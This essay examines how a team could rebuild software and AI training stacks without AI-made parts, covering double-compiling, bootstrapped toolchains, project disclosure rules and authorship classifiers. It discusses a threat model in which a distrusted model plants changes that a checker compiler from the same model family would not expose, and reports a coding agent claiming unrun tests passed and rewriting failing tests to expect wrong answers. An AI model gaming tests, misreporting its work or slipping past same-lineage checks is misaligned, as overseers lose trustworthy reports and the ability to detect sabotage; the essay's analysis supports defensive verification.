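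The 256-byte seed is 512 hexadecimal digits, which fit on a page, and an engineer with the chip maker's manual can work out what every instruction does. The later stages are too large to check comfortably in that form, but people can read their source code instead and watch the previous stage translate it. They still have to read the source because a trustworthy seed removes the worry that an older compiler inserted something during translation, but doesn't protect against something harmful in the source itself.

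Organizers who want a readable starting point have to check what a particular build began with, because a project's name doesn't reliably indicate the size of its seed. Helsing calls stage0-posix the literal root of nixpkgs, the collection of build instructions behind NixOS. But the version of nixpkgs that Malka and colleagues attacked started from roughly twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler and the tampered copy of strip.

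### Checking a compiler by compiling it twice

Diverse double-compiling lets a team check its existing compiler instead of replacing it by growing a toolchain from a seed. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the details and gave the first public demonstration. The method needs the compiler's source code and a separate compiler that the team has good reason to believe does not contain the same tampering.

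Call the existing compiler A, its source code s, and the separate compiler T. The steps below apply to the common case where A's makers built it by compiling s with an earlier build of the same source.

1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. A tampered compiler can pass this check, but a failure shows that some setting, such as a time stamp, is out of control.
2. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
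3. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will normally differ from A, because two compilers seldom translate a program into the same instructions. But if A is a faithful translation of s, A and B should behave alike, since both are translations of the same program. The dissertation gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two correct compilers will turn it into different files, but both files will print 4. A and B are themselves compilers, so their output is another program. Given the same source code and settings, they should produce the same file, bit for bit.

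A played no part in making C, so any hidden change in A could not have got into C that way. If the two files match, A contains nothing that isn't in its source code. If they differ, either somebody has tampered with A or one of the method's conditions has failed. The method requires that T interpret the source code as intended, that the settings that affect the output agree, and that the compiler always give the same output for the same input.

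Meeting these conditions takes some work. In Wheeler's demonstration with a small compiler called tcc, the release of GCC he used checked code more strictly than older releases, so it would not compile an early version of tcc until he removed some optional declarations from the source. Wheeler's dissertation adds a formal proof and extends the method to compilers that came from a different "parent" compiler. It also reports a trial on GCC and another on a compiler with known tampering, which the method detected.

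Double-compiling suggests that organizers should amend the strict rule to accept any part that somebody has reproduced exactly from allowed source code with allowed tools. Suppose people wrote a compiler's source code, but somebody first built it with an AI-written compiler. The recursive rule excludes the resulting file, A. If the team now carries out the steps with a T that the rule allows, the rule also allows the result, C. When C and A match, they are the same sequence of bytes, so it makes no sense to allow one and forbid the other. This amendment wouldn't admit the AI-written parsing library in the earlier example, because its source code came from a model.

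Wheeler recommends an old compiler for T, since its developers could hardly have planted malicious code aimed at a compiler that did not exist yet. An old compiler also suits a strict rebuild, because one from 2015 predates coding agents. Its age therefore helps guard against both tampering and AI authorship. The copy has to be as old as it looks, so Wheeler prefers protected original disks to a fresh download.

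### Two compilers from one model family

A spare compiler used to be expensive to write, but Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the agents wrote one in two weeks for about $20,000. The recursive rule as stated doesn't clearly forbid having a model write T as well, because a compiler that only checks A adds nothing to the finished system and wasn't used to make any part of it. The objection is that two compilers written by the same model family are likely to go wrong in the same places.

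Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how this happens even when programmers work entirely separately. Take a large population of programs written to the same specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If x is a difficult case, θ(x) is high. Now pick two programs at random. The chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

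P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the two programs' failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be just (mean of θ)². The variance, which can't be negative, is the extra risk from some inputs being harder than others.

Suppose a tenth of all inputs are tricky and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any one of them, while no program fails on the rest. A program picked at random then fails on 1% of inputs overall. Two programs can both fail only on the tricky tenth, where the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of all inputs, or one in 1,000. If their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. The formula also gives 0.001, with 0.0001 from the squared mean and 0.0009 from the variance. Once one program has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input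 is 10%, not 1%. The failures would be independent only if every input that matters in practice were equally hard.

For compilers from one model family, the relevant population is all the compilers that the family might have written. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to a builder and a checker that may come from different populations. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In the example, the two programs would never fail together if another family failed on a different tenth of the inputs, but changing families would bring no benefit if it failed on the same tenth. Ghanem expects considerable overlap even between different companies' models, since they learn from much of the same public code, but the article reports no experiment of its own.

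Experiments with AI-written programs find overlapping failures, and the overlap is usually worse within a single model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. With five versions, the average share of problems solved completely rose from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, this percentage was below 30%.

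*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-defense program. The new study used 48 programs from five AI coding tools and ran them on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

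Changing the coding tool made identical failures only somewhat less common. Among programs that failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). A coding tool is only a rough stand-in for a model family, because one of the five ran models from two companies. The programs were still of some use as checks on each other, since majority votes among three of them cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

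*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of AI agents performing missions in pairs, measures how much the odds of one agent failing rise when the other has failed. The odds rose about 18-fold even in the weakest case, where agents from different vendors worked side by side. They rose most, about 784-fold, between two copies of one model, but there one agent passed its work to the other, so an early error could have spoiled the later work. These figures give an idea of the difference between using one model and using two vendors, but the tasks were not compilers, so the figures wouldn't carry over directly.

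Knight and Leveson found that human programmers also make some of the same mistakes, but Wheeler argues in his dissertation that this doesn't undermine double-compiling. Shared bugs matter to the method only if both compilers mistranslate the same source code in the same way, and mature compilers have usually passed large test suites, which often include compiling themselves. The method is meant to catch deliberate, self-copying tampering, which takes clever programming and is very unlikely to turn up by accident in two compilers at once.

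The argument is convincing when separate groups of people wrote the compilers, because an attacker then has to get into two development processes. Most of the method's strength comes from that requirement. If both compilers come from a single model family, the attacker may need to get into only one process. If a company runs a rebuild because it fears that its model has been planting changes, a compiler written by the same model could contain a matching change, and the comparison would find no difference. The Eckhardt–Lee formula can't be used to estimate that risk, because it models accidental failures. A compiler from an unrelated model would be a better check, and an old one written by people would be better still.

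### Who wrote the code above the seed

Helix comes closer than most projects to what a strict rebuild of an AI system would need, because its chain continues from the seed to programs that run on a graphics processor. After M2-Planet, the chain has a compiler for a subset of C and then Helix's own compiler, which is written in the Helix language and is 698,392 bytes. According to Helix, a single command deletes the ready-made copies and rebuilds the whole chain in about a minute. The project has used the compiler's output to train a very small language model on a consumer graphics card, and the results stayed within 0.0009% of a separate calculation.

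The chain stops short of the graphics chip. Helix produces PTX, a readable intermediate language for Nvidia's processors. Nvidia's *PTX Compiler APIs* explains that a further compiler has to turn PTX into assembly code for a particular processor. Helix uses ptxas, a closed Nvidia program, for that step. Nobody outside Nvidia can read its source code or check who wrote it, so nothing Helix runs on the card can be shown to meet the strict rule. A team could avoid ptxas by training much more slowly on an ordinary processor, but Helix's list of components still taken on trust also includes the operating system, the processor and the processor's built-in code.

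Helix used double-compiling for one stage of the chain. GCC and the compiler built from the seed both compiled the same Helix source code and produced identical files, which is good evidence that neither compiler had inserted hidden code. The project makes no such claim for the rest of the chain, and it reported that nobody independent of the author had yet reproduced the result.

None of these checks settles whether AI wrote any of the source code. Helix's *Built in the open. Closed with proof* names Anthony DeMarco as "founder and sole author", but one of the project's listed reviewers is "of a different model lineage (ChatGPT)". The wording suggests that an AI model other than ChatGPT had some part in the work. It may have written code, or only run tests. The stages up to M2-Planet came from other projects, so the doubt is mainly about the two compilers above it, which account for most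 of the bytes in the ladder.

Until somebody settles that, Helix can't serve as an example of a toolchain made without AI. It is a good example of a toolchain whose construction outsiders can repeat and, down to PTX, largely inspect. A reader who goes through all 299 bytes of the seed and every line of source code above it will know what the programs do and how each one came from the last. The reader still has to rely on records people kept while writing the code to learn who wrote it.

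## Finding out which parts AI wrote

The strict version of the rebuild test bans AI-made parts, so the organizers have to know which parts those are. They often can't tell from the code itself, because a model can write a sorting routine identical to a person's. They need provenance, a record of who or what produced a piece of code or text. If nobody kept one at the time, they have to guess from the code's style or age.

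### Degrees of AI authorship

Suppose a library needs a function that reads a settings file. A model might generate it and an engineer might merge it unread, or merge it after checking every line and correcting two mistakes. The engineer might instead ask a chatbot how to handle an awkward file format, then write the function alone. Or a person might have written the function in C years ago, and a model might now translate it into Rust.

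Whether an engineer reviewed the generated function doesn't affect the origin claim, since a model wrote it either way. Review matters more for the recovery claim. If a company stops trusting a model, it has more reason to keep code that a careful person has read, though a reader can miss a well-hidden flaw.

A function that an engineer wrote after getting advice from a chatbot should count as human-written, like anything else people write using what they learned from AI. If the engineer only retyped the chatbot's code, the function should count as AI-written, because the text is still the model's.

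Translation is the hardest of these cases. When a model translates a person's C function into Rust, the design is the person's but the model wrote every line of the new version. A compiler also translates code, but it follows fixed rules that people can inspect, while a language model might leave out a check or handle an unusual input differently. The organizers should therefore count the Rust version as AI-written. This usually makes little extra work for the team, because it can go back to the C original.

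Most files contain both human-written and AI-written lines. Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores each change as a "commit" with an author, a date and a description. One Git command lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. An organizer could use that command to find the AI-written lines if every commit were accurately labeled as human or AI work, but a label applies to a whole commit, which may contain both. And if someone later re-indents the file, Git lists that person as the author of every line unless the organizer sets Git to skip that commit.

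### What GCC and LLVM ask contributors to declare

The compiler projects GCC and LLVM adopted very different rules in 2026. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC declines any "legally significant" contribution that includes AI-generated content or derives from it. The phrase comes from copyright practice and means around 15 lines of code or text, as It's FOSS explains in *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*. GCC's maintainers may accept smaller AI-written changes, but any commit with AI-generated content needs an "Assisted-by" tag, a line in the commit description that discloses the AI's help.

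GCC comes closer than LLVM to what a strict rebuild needs, but AI-written code can still enter it in several ways. Small changes from one person can add up to a legally significant amount, but small changes from different people apparently don't. If a hundred contributors each submitted ten lines written by a model, GCC could accept all thousand lines without breaking its rule. The tags would at least show where those lines were.

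The policy also exempts test cases, which are small programs that developers compile to check that the compiler works. Test cases don't produce or alter any part of the compiler, so an organizer applying the recursive rule could accept a GCC release with AI-written tests, unless they worry that a model wrote weak tests to hide a fault.

The exemption for code imported from other projects is more serious. GCC's example is libsanitizer, a library that helps programmers find memory errors. GCC imports it from LLVM, so LLVM's rules apply to it. Programs include it only when a programmer turns on those checks, and a rebuild team could leave it out.

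LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any tool, provided they read and review the output before asking anyone else to. They must label contributions that contain "substantial amounts" of generated content, but the policy says the labels are meant to help reviewers, "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. Maintainers wanted to stop wasting time on code that its contributors hadn't read. A label on the proposed change is enough for that purpose, but not for an organizer who needs to know years later whether a model wrote a particular function. Since smaller amounts need no label, an unlabeled change may still contain AI-written code.

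LLVM's choice affects most people who train models on graphics processors. Nvidia's and AMD's compilers for these chips build on LLVM, and so does Triton, a language for writing fast routines for PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training models. If an LLVM release contains a single AI-written function, the recursive rule excludes that release and everything compiled with it, and LLVM's labels can't show that a release contains none. Chip makers don't always use the latest LLVM, so a team might find a GPU compiler built on a release several years old. The team would still have to ask the chip maker who wrote the rest of the compiler. Helix's own compiler avoids LLVM but still depends on Nvidia's ptxas.

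### How the Linux kernel gave up its label

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and includes many of its drivers. Its developers tried to label AI-assisted changes across the whole project, and their experience suggests that such a record is hard to keep.

The original tag named both the AI tool and the exact model. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled the reasons on the developers' mailing list in July. The project could find the commits a model might have affected if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. A company that had stopped trusting one of its models would also need a list of the commits that model might have affected.

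Few contributors used the tag. Corbet counted it on 706 commits, about 5% of the total, in the first test release of Linux 7.2. Another developer, Vlastimil Babka, argued in a message quoted by Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) that the project could not enforce the rule. A contributor could deny having used AI, and even if the code looked suspicious, there would be "no definite proof". Babka also argued that the rule penalized honest people, so contributors would naturally keep quiet about using AI.

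Some developers also objected that naming models in the project's permanent history gave AI companies free advertising. In a patch of July 22, Corbet proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting changes. The shorter tag would address the complaint but remove the information needed to trace one model's work. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the AI had done, for example "design, codegen, tests". This would suit a rebuild test better because a reader could tell a model that wrote the code from one that only tested it.

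By October, about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the test releases of Linux 7.3 had the tag, and developers believed actual AI use was much wider, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The kernel's maintainers then agreed to stop requiring it. The current version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page no longer mentions the tag, though a person must still review all AI-generated code and take responsibility for it.

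According to a news report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the personal blog LPAR, maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. But they agreed that contributors could explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. An organizer would then have to search years of email and match each letter to the code that the project finally accepted. The post objects that if serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them.

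A company that says its system contains nothing made by AI is making a claim about authorship, and the quality of the code isn't evidence for that claim. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks authorship is the wrong thing to ask about. He joked that developers might as well have to give up compilers and write assembly code to prove that they understood their programs. He has a good case when it comes to running a software project, because a maintainer needs code that works and a contributor who can explain it, and knowing whether a model was involved doesn't establish either.

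*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that kernel developers have secured funding to run several AI models as reviewers on each patch, and to use models to create and edit commit messages. A change may therefore have code written by a person and a description written by a model. An organizer would have to check the two separately, since the code is a tool and the description is a document.

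| Kind of contribution | GCC | LLVM | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, unread | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| AI-generated, reviewed | Small changes and test cases, with a tag | Allowed, with a label if substantial | Allowed, with no tag in the history |
| Human-written after AI advice | Allowed, no tag needed | Allowed, no label needed | Allowed, no tag needed |

None of the three projects has a separate rule for code that a model translated from a person's original, so such code presumably counts as AI-generated.

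### What traces and classifiers can find

Even without a disclosure rule, AI tools often leave traces, such as an agent's name in a commit description or a bot account. Bodkin and colleagues searched for these traces at 224 organizations with AI projects on GitHub. They covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in each quarter they studied. By mid-2026, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI being used to write code.

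Bodkin and colleagues call their figure for AI use a minimum, and their control period suggests that the true figure could be much higher. Their methods found no AI use in that period, the first quarter of 2024, yet GitHub had been selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, since June 2022, and many programmers were using it. Copilot's suggestions appeared in the programmer's editor and, once accepted, looked like ordinary typing. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI use on a programmer's own machine can be traced only if the programmer discloses it or someone monitors the machine, audits its use or analyzes the code.

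A company that keeps logs of everything its models produce can search them for passages that match its own code. This would find most AI-written code that was merged unchanged, but would miss code that an engineer had rewritten heavily or obtained from an outside model.

Where there are no traces, the organizers can try a classifier, a program that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. To build one, researchers can collect functions that people wrote before language models existed, have a model write new functions for the same jobs, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. It learns differences in naming, comments, layout and error handling. These differences vary between models, and an automatic formatter removes some of them, so a good score on one collection of code doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Very short functions are especially hard to classify,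 because there may be only one sensible way to write them.

Even a fairly accurate classifier would not be good enough for the strict version. In a codebase of 2,000 files, 200 of them written by AI, a classifier that catches 90% of AI-written files and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones would catch 180 AI-written files and miss 20. It would also flag 90 of the 1,800 human-written files, so a third of the 270 flagged files would be false positives. If the team rewrote all 270 by hand, it would replace 90 unnecessarily and still have 20 that break the rule.

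The results depend heavily on how much AI-written code there was to begin with. The same classifier would do as follows on three codebases of 2,000 files:

| AI-written files | Caught | Missed | Human-written files flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 99 | 85% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 90 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 25 | 2% |

Most of the flags are wrong in the codebase with almost no AI-written code, the kind a strict team would hope to start from. In the mostly AI-written codebase, nearly all the flags are right, but 150 AI-written files go unflagged.

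If a second, equally accurate classifier were added and any file flagged by either one were rejected, the number of missed files would fall from 20 to 2, assuming the two made mistakes independently. The number of wrongly flagged files would rise from 90 to about 176. The reduction in missed files would probably be smaller in practice, because both classifiers are likely to misclassify short or heavily edited files. Separately written programs similarly fail together on difficult inputs.

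Classifiers are better at estimating how much code AI wrote than at finding it. In the example with 200 AI-written files, the classifier flags 270 of 2,000, or 13.5%. If nobody had used AI it would have flagged 5%, and if AI had written everything it would have flagged 90%. The estimated share is therefore

(13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 8.5 / 85 = 10%,

which is correct, even though a third of the flags are wrong. The estimate of AI-written Python functions in *Science* also came from a classifier. An estimate like that can be sound as long as the researchers know the error rates for the kind of code they are studying. It still doesn't give an organizer a list of files to remove.

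### Five hundred dependencies

Most software relies on other people's packages, which rely on further packages. Suppose a training program needs 500 of them, and each has a 1% chance of containing AI-written code. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 500 are clean is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7%. On average, five packages would contain some AI-written code, and nobody would know which five.

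The chances aren't independent, because the same people often maintain several packages, and a maintainer who avoids AI in one probably avoids it in the others. Clean packages would then tend to come in groups, and the probability that all 500 are clean would be higher than 0.7%. But 1% is a generous assumption for any package that people have worked on during 2026. For even odds that all 500 are clean, each package's chance of containing AI-written code would have to be below about 0.14%, and no label or classifier described here can provide that much confidence.

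Using fewer packages helps more than investigating each one a little better. If each package still has a 1% chance of containing AI-written code, cutting the number from 500 to 50 raises the probability that none of them contains any to about 61%. The team would have to write more of the code itself, which would make the rebuild slower but test more of the team's skill.

### A cut-off date instead of authorship records

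The organizers can also avoid having to find out who made each tool or document by letting the team use only those made before a cut-off date. If a file dates from before useful AI coding tools existed, a general-purpose model almost certainly didn't write it.

A cut-off at the start of June 2021 is safer than one at the end of 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. GitHub opened a preview of Copilot in June 2021, so some code from the following 18 months came from a language model. The earlier cut-off prevents the team from using another year and a half of human work. It also doesn't rule out every narrow optimizer or machine-designed circuit, so the organizers would still need the exception for narrow systems or an even earlier date.

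A date rule makes far more mistakes than a classifier, but nearly all of them are rejections of files that people wrote. If 800 of the 2,000 files in the earlier example are older than the cut-off and all 200 AI-written files are newer, the rule rejects all 200, along with 1,000 files that people wrote. That loss is often acceptable to an organizer who has to support a claim that nothing came from AI.

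The organizers need a copy of each file that somebody else stored before the cut-off, because Git lets programmers give a commit any date they like. Several public archives can supply such copies.

Software Heritage, an archive started by the French research institute Inria, collects public source code and its development history. It records when it visited each project and calculates an identifier for each file from its contents. If someone changes even one character, the identifier no longer matches. An organizer who finds a file in the record of a May 2021 visit therefore has good evidence that the file existed by then.

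Debian, a version of Linux maintained mainly by volunteers, has a snapshot archive that stores its ready-to-install packages as they stood on past dates, going back to 2005. A team can use it to install an entire operating system from a chosen day, including compilers and libraries. Installing an old release of Debian with its current updates is different, because Debian's developers repair old releases for years, and an update to a 2021 release may contain code from 2025.

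The team also needs an archive of documents. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes large dated collections of web pages, and the organizers could add a plain keyword search to one from before the cut-off. The team could then read old manuals and forum answers as they were before anyone rewrote them with AI. The collections have gaps, so the organizers should check beforehand that the one they choose includes the manuals for the team's hardware.

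The main drawback of a cut-off date is that the team builds an older kind of system. Drivers from 2021 don't support graphics cards made in 2025, so with a cut-off in June 2021, the team would probably have to find Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, or something older. It could not install FlashAttention, a 2022 program that speeds up the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. It also could not install vLLM, a serving program released in 2023. People designed both, and engineers who remember how they work could write their own versions, but that would take time.

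The age of the system hardly matters for the origin claim, but it matters more for the skill claim. An engineer who joined the field in 2024 might lose days to quirks of old software that later versions fixed, and could fail because they don't know the tools of 2021 rather than because they depend on AI.

A cut-off date can defeat the purpose of testing the recovery claim. A company may store its current model's weights in a compact number format that older chips can't process directly, so a working system from 2021 might not run the model customers use. It would also lack years of security fixes, making it a poor choice for a service on the open internet. An old system could still be valuable if the team keeps it offline and uses it as a trusted place to compile and check newer code.

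The organizers can make a cutoff date less restrictive by allowing named exceptions. For example, they might accept everything from before June 2021, plus one recent driver whose maker has confirmed in writing who wrote it. Each exception depends on someone's word, so the test report should list them all.

### Zero or a threshold

A rule that allows no AI-made content is easy to state, and it is the only one that fits a claim that a system contains none. But nobody can show that recent software meets it. It also treats a codebase with one generated comment the same as one that a model wrote entirely.

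Several projects use thresholds instead, such as GCC's limit of about 15 lines and LLVM's vaguer "substantial amounts." It's FOSS reports that members of Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source projects, voted 358 to 144 to ban projects built mostly from AI-generated code. These limits were chosen for reasons such as copyright and the burden on reviewers, so there is no particular reason for a rebuild test to use the same ones.

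Organizers can check a threshold by sampling. Suppose the rule requires AI to have written fewer than 1% of 2,000 files, so 20 would be too many. The organizers draw 300 files at random and investigate each one by asking its author, reading the discussion around it and looking for an archived copy from before the cut-off. If AI wrote 20 of the 2,000 files, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, so finding none is good evidence that the team has met the threshold. If the rule allows no AI-written files, the organizers have to investigate all 2,000. Under either rule, the cautious choice is to count a file as AI-written if its author can't be found or doesn't remember.

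The percentage of code that AI wrote can be misleading, because some lines matter far more than others. If AI wrote 1% of a codebase, that 1% might be spelling corrections in error messages or the routine that does most of the arithmetic in training. The second would undermine a claim that people had built the system.

It is better to set a separate limit on AI-written code for each component. The organizers could allow none in the compiler, the numerical routines and the training code, where they would investigate every file, and a small share in installation scripts and tools that only display results. That would be a reasonable rule for testing skill, because who wrote an installation script has little to do with whether the team can train a model.

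A company that fears sabotage can't rely on a threshold based on line counts. A single altered line in a build script can change every program the script builds, so a codebase that is 99.9% human-written may be no safer than one that is half AI-written. The company would need to know which changes came from the model it distrusts, which the kernel's original tag was meant to record. Without such records, it would have to go back to copies from before it began using that model and have people redo or recheck every change made since.

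## The tool-permitted version: AI-written compilers and libraries allowed

In the tool-permitted version of the rebuild test, the team may install any existing software, whether people or AI wrote it, except the system it is supposed to rebuild. The team still may not use live AI help or AI-written documents. This version spares the organizers much of the work of tracing authorship.

The usual case for this version is an argument from ordinary tool use, which has three premises:

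1. Engineers have always used tools they could not have made.
2. Nobody counted the use of such tools as being helped.
3. A tool's author makes no difference to its user's skill.

If all three are true, someone who writes a training program and compiles it with an AI-written compiler has done it without AI help, just like someone who used GCC in 2015.

The first premise is true of physicists as well as engineers. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) acknowledges that few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. The tools didn't have to be reliable either. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 new bugs and found that every compiler tested sometimes turned a valid program into a wrong one without warning.

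The third premise is true of identical tools. If a person and a model wrote the same compiler, byte for byte, an engineer would do the same work with either copy, so authorship alone can't change how much skill the work takes. But AI-written tools may tend to do different jobs. A model can cheaply write a tool that only one team will ever need, such as a generator that reads a one-page settings file and produces a complete training program. The premise therefore doesn't show that a team with AI-written tools has as much left to do as a team with human-written ones.

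In "Cognitive Ability and the Extended Cognition Thesis" (2010), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that a person who forms a true belief with the help of an instrument has knowledge only if their own ability deserves significant credit for the success. By a similar standard, an engineer who designs a training program and then compiles it deserves credit for the program. An engineer who fills in the generator's settings file doesn't, whether an AI or a person wrote the generator.

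"The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is less helpful. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries and trusts. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory. A compiler might be part of an engineer's abilities in the same way, but so might a chatbot the engineer consults all day, which every version of the test forbids. Their condition that the notebook be reliably available matters for a recovery test, because a compiler on a local disk still works in an outage and a hosted model may not.

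### A road across Antarctica

The second premise is the weakest because people disagree about whether a tool counts as help. Polar travelers had a similar dispute over the word "unassisted".

In late 2018, Colin O'Brady and Louis Rudd each set out to make the first solo, unsupported and unassisted crossing of Antarctica, pulling 300-pound sleds. According to a 2020 National Geographic article that challenged O'Brady's claim, accepting even a cup of coffee at the South Pole research station would have disqualified them. But for about the last 360 of O'Brady's 932 miles, both men followed the South Pole Overland Traverse, a flagged route on which tractors haul supplies to the station.

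In *Request for Retraction*, O'Brady (2020) replied that he had followed the definitions of Antarctic Logistics and Expeditions (ALE), the company that supports most private expeditions there. "Unsupported" meant no resupply or outside help, and "unassisted" meant no power aids such as kites. Neither definition mentioned roads. The climber Conrad Anker thought a tractor road was "a bigger 'aid' than a kite", as Willamette Week's *National Geographic Alleges Portland Endurance Athlete Colin O'Brady Exaggerated His Impossible Journey* (2020) reports. Rudd, whom O'Brady quotes, called the road a hideous surface and said he had mostly done better skiing beside it. But he also said he had chosen the route because its crevasses were well understood, so the road helped him even when he wasn't on it.

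Eric Philips, the president of a polar guides' association, told O'Brady that the labels were "hopelessly inadequate" and that he was starting work on new ones. An early proposal for the Polar Expeditions Classification Scheme (PECS), published by Explorersweb, counts a kite as a mode of travel, which the expedition's label must name, and a prepared road as support. This reversed the standing of O'Brady's crossing and the solo kite crossing that the Norwegian Børge Ousland made in 1996–97.

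| Crossing | ALE's definitions | PECS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ousland: kite, no road | Unsupported, assisted | Unsupported |
| O'Brady: skis only, then a road | Unsupported, unassisted | Supported |

The road resembles an AI-written compiler because others made it beforehand for their own purposes and it couldn't respond to the traveler's difficulties. Whether such a thing counts as help depends on the skill being tested. Finding a safe way across the ice is part of polar travel, so a marked road replaces some of the skill. The current rules in PECS's *A to Z Definitions* still allow satellite phones and weather forecasts. Similarly, a compiler does none of the work of designing a training program, but if the team is supposed to rebuild the toolchain, it does nearly all of the work. The second premise therefore holds only for tools whose work is outside the target.

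PECS also bars unsupported travelers from skiing within two kilometers of a road, except for short stretches such as crossings. This ban applies even to people who ski beside the road for safety. A rebuild team could similarly benefit from an AI-written training program without running it, by reading it and copying its structure. The organizers should therefore forbid the team from reading or installing the target's existing source code.

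O'Brady also argued that ALE would support no other route for solo travelers that season. In his book he said the company had more or less ordered him to take that route, which ALE disputes, according to Star Tribune's *'The Impossible First,' by Colin O'Brady*. A lack of alternatives may excuse using the road, but the road was still an aid. Likewise, if the only driver that works with a rebuild team's chips was written by a model, the team should still report that.

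PECS no longer recognizes the word "unassisted", and it treats a journey as supported unless it is labeled otherwise. Similarly, readers of a rebuild report could sensibly assume that the team used AI-written tools unless the report states otherwise.

### Whether anybody understands the tool

Even if a tool does none of the work under test, using it may depend on knowledge that nobody has. Heidari and Mohseni argue that AI differs from earlier tools in this respect, in reply to the objection that science has always lost understanding to its tools. They say that when people stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom others could question. AI can take over a task "without any human holding the understanding it displaces". It can also check the results, which earlier tools left to people.

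John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that people can reasonably believe something without having the evidence themselves if they have good reason to think that an expert has it. An engineer who has never read GCC's source code trusts it on that basis, and somebody on the GCC project can explain the relevant part. If an AI wrote the compiler, there may be no person who can explain it.

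An expert who supervises an AI writing a compiler may still not understand all of it. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Biggar describes how Claude Code wrote every line of a compiler for Darklang, a programming language he had worked on since 2016. He has a PhD in compiler design and often corrected the agent's plans, yet he writes that he has no idea what some of the optimizations do and couldn't explain the data structure behind the compiler's lists. The agent also reported that tests had passed when it hadn't run them, and sometimes changed a failing test to expect the wrong answer, so the tests needed checking too.

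One reply is that people understand the methods even when nobody knows the particular code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, examined the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote. He found a familiar textbook design that resembles LLVM's, and he could point out its flaws. The optimizations that puzzled Biggar are also standard techniques that other compiler engineers could explain. This answers part of the objection. But *An LLM generated C compiler*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, reports that at least one of the same compiler's optimizations did nothing in basic tests, although the source contains code that is supposed to perform it. A specialist relying on general knowledge would have expected it to work.

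People can also regain understanding of a tool, since its source code is available and a person with enough time can read it. Human-written programs need this too when their authors retire, although somebody usually understood them when they were new. Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers reporting AI-found results state whether any human can explain why the results hold. Organizers could do the same for tools by naming a person who can explain each important one, or recording that they found nobody.

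The objection is strongest against the recovery claim. Four engineers who write a training program are no less skilled at it if no one understands their compiler. But a company that has to keep a system running without AI will eventually need to repair its tools.

### When the compiler has a bug

The C compiler that 16 Claude agents wrote for about $20,000 shows what such a repair might involve. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took nearly 2,000 sessions. In February 2026 the compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a bootable Linux for three processor families, though for x86 it still called GCC to compile part of the startup code. A Hacker News commenter who tried to build the same Linux version succeeded for RISC-V but got many errors for 64-bit x86.

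The front page of Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler* states that Claude wrote all the code and all the documentation except one paragraph. In that paragraph, the human author recommends against using the compiler, because nobody has validated it, and warns that the documentation may contain false claims. Under the tool-permitted version, a team could install this compiler but couldn't read its design documents.

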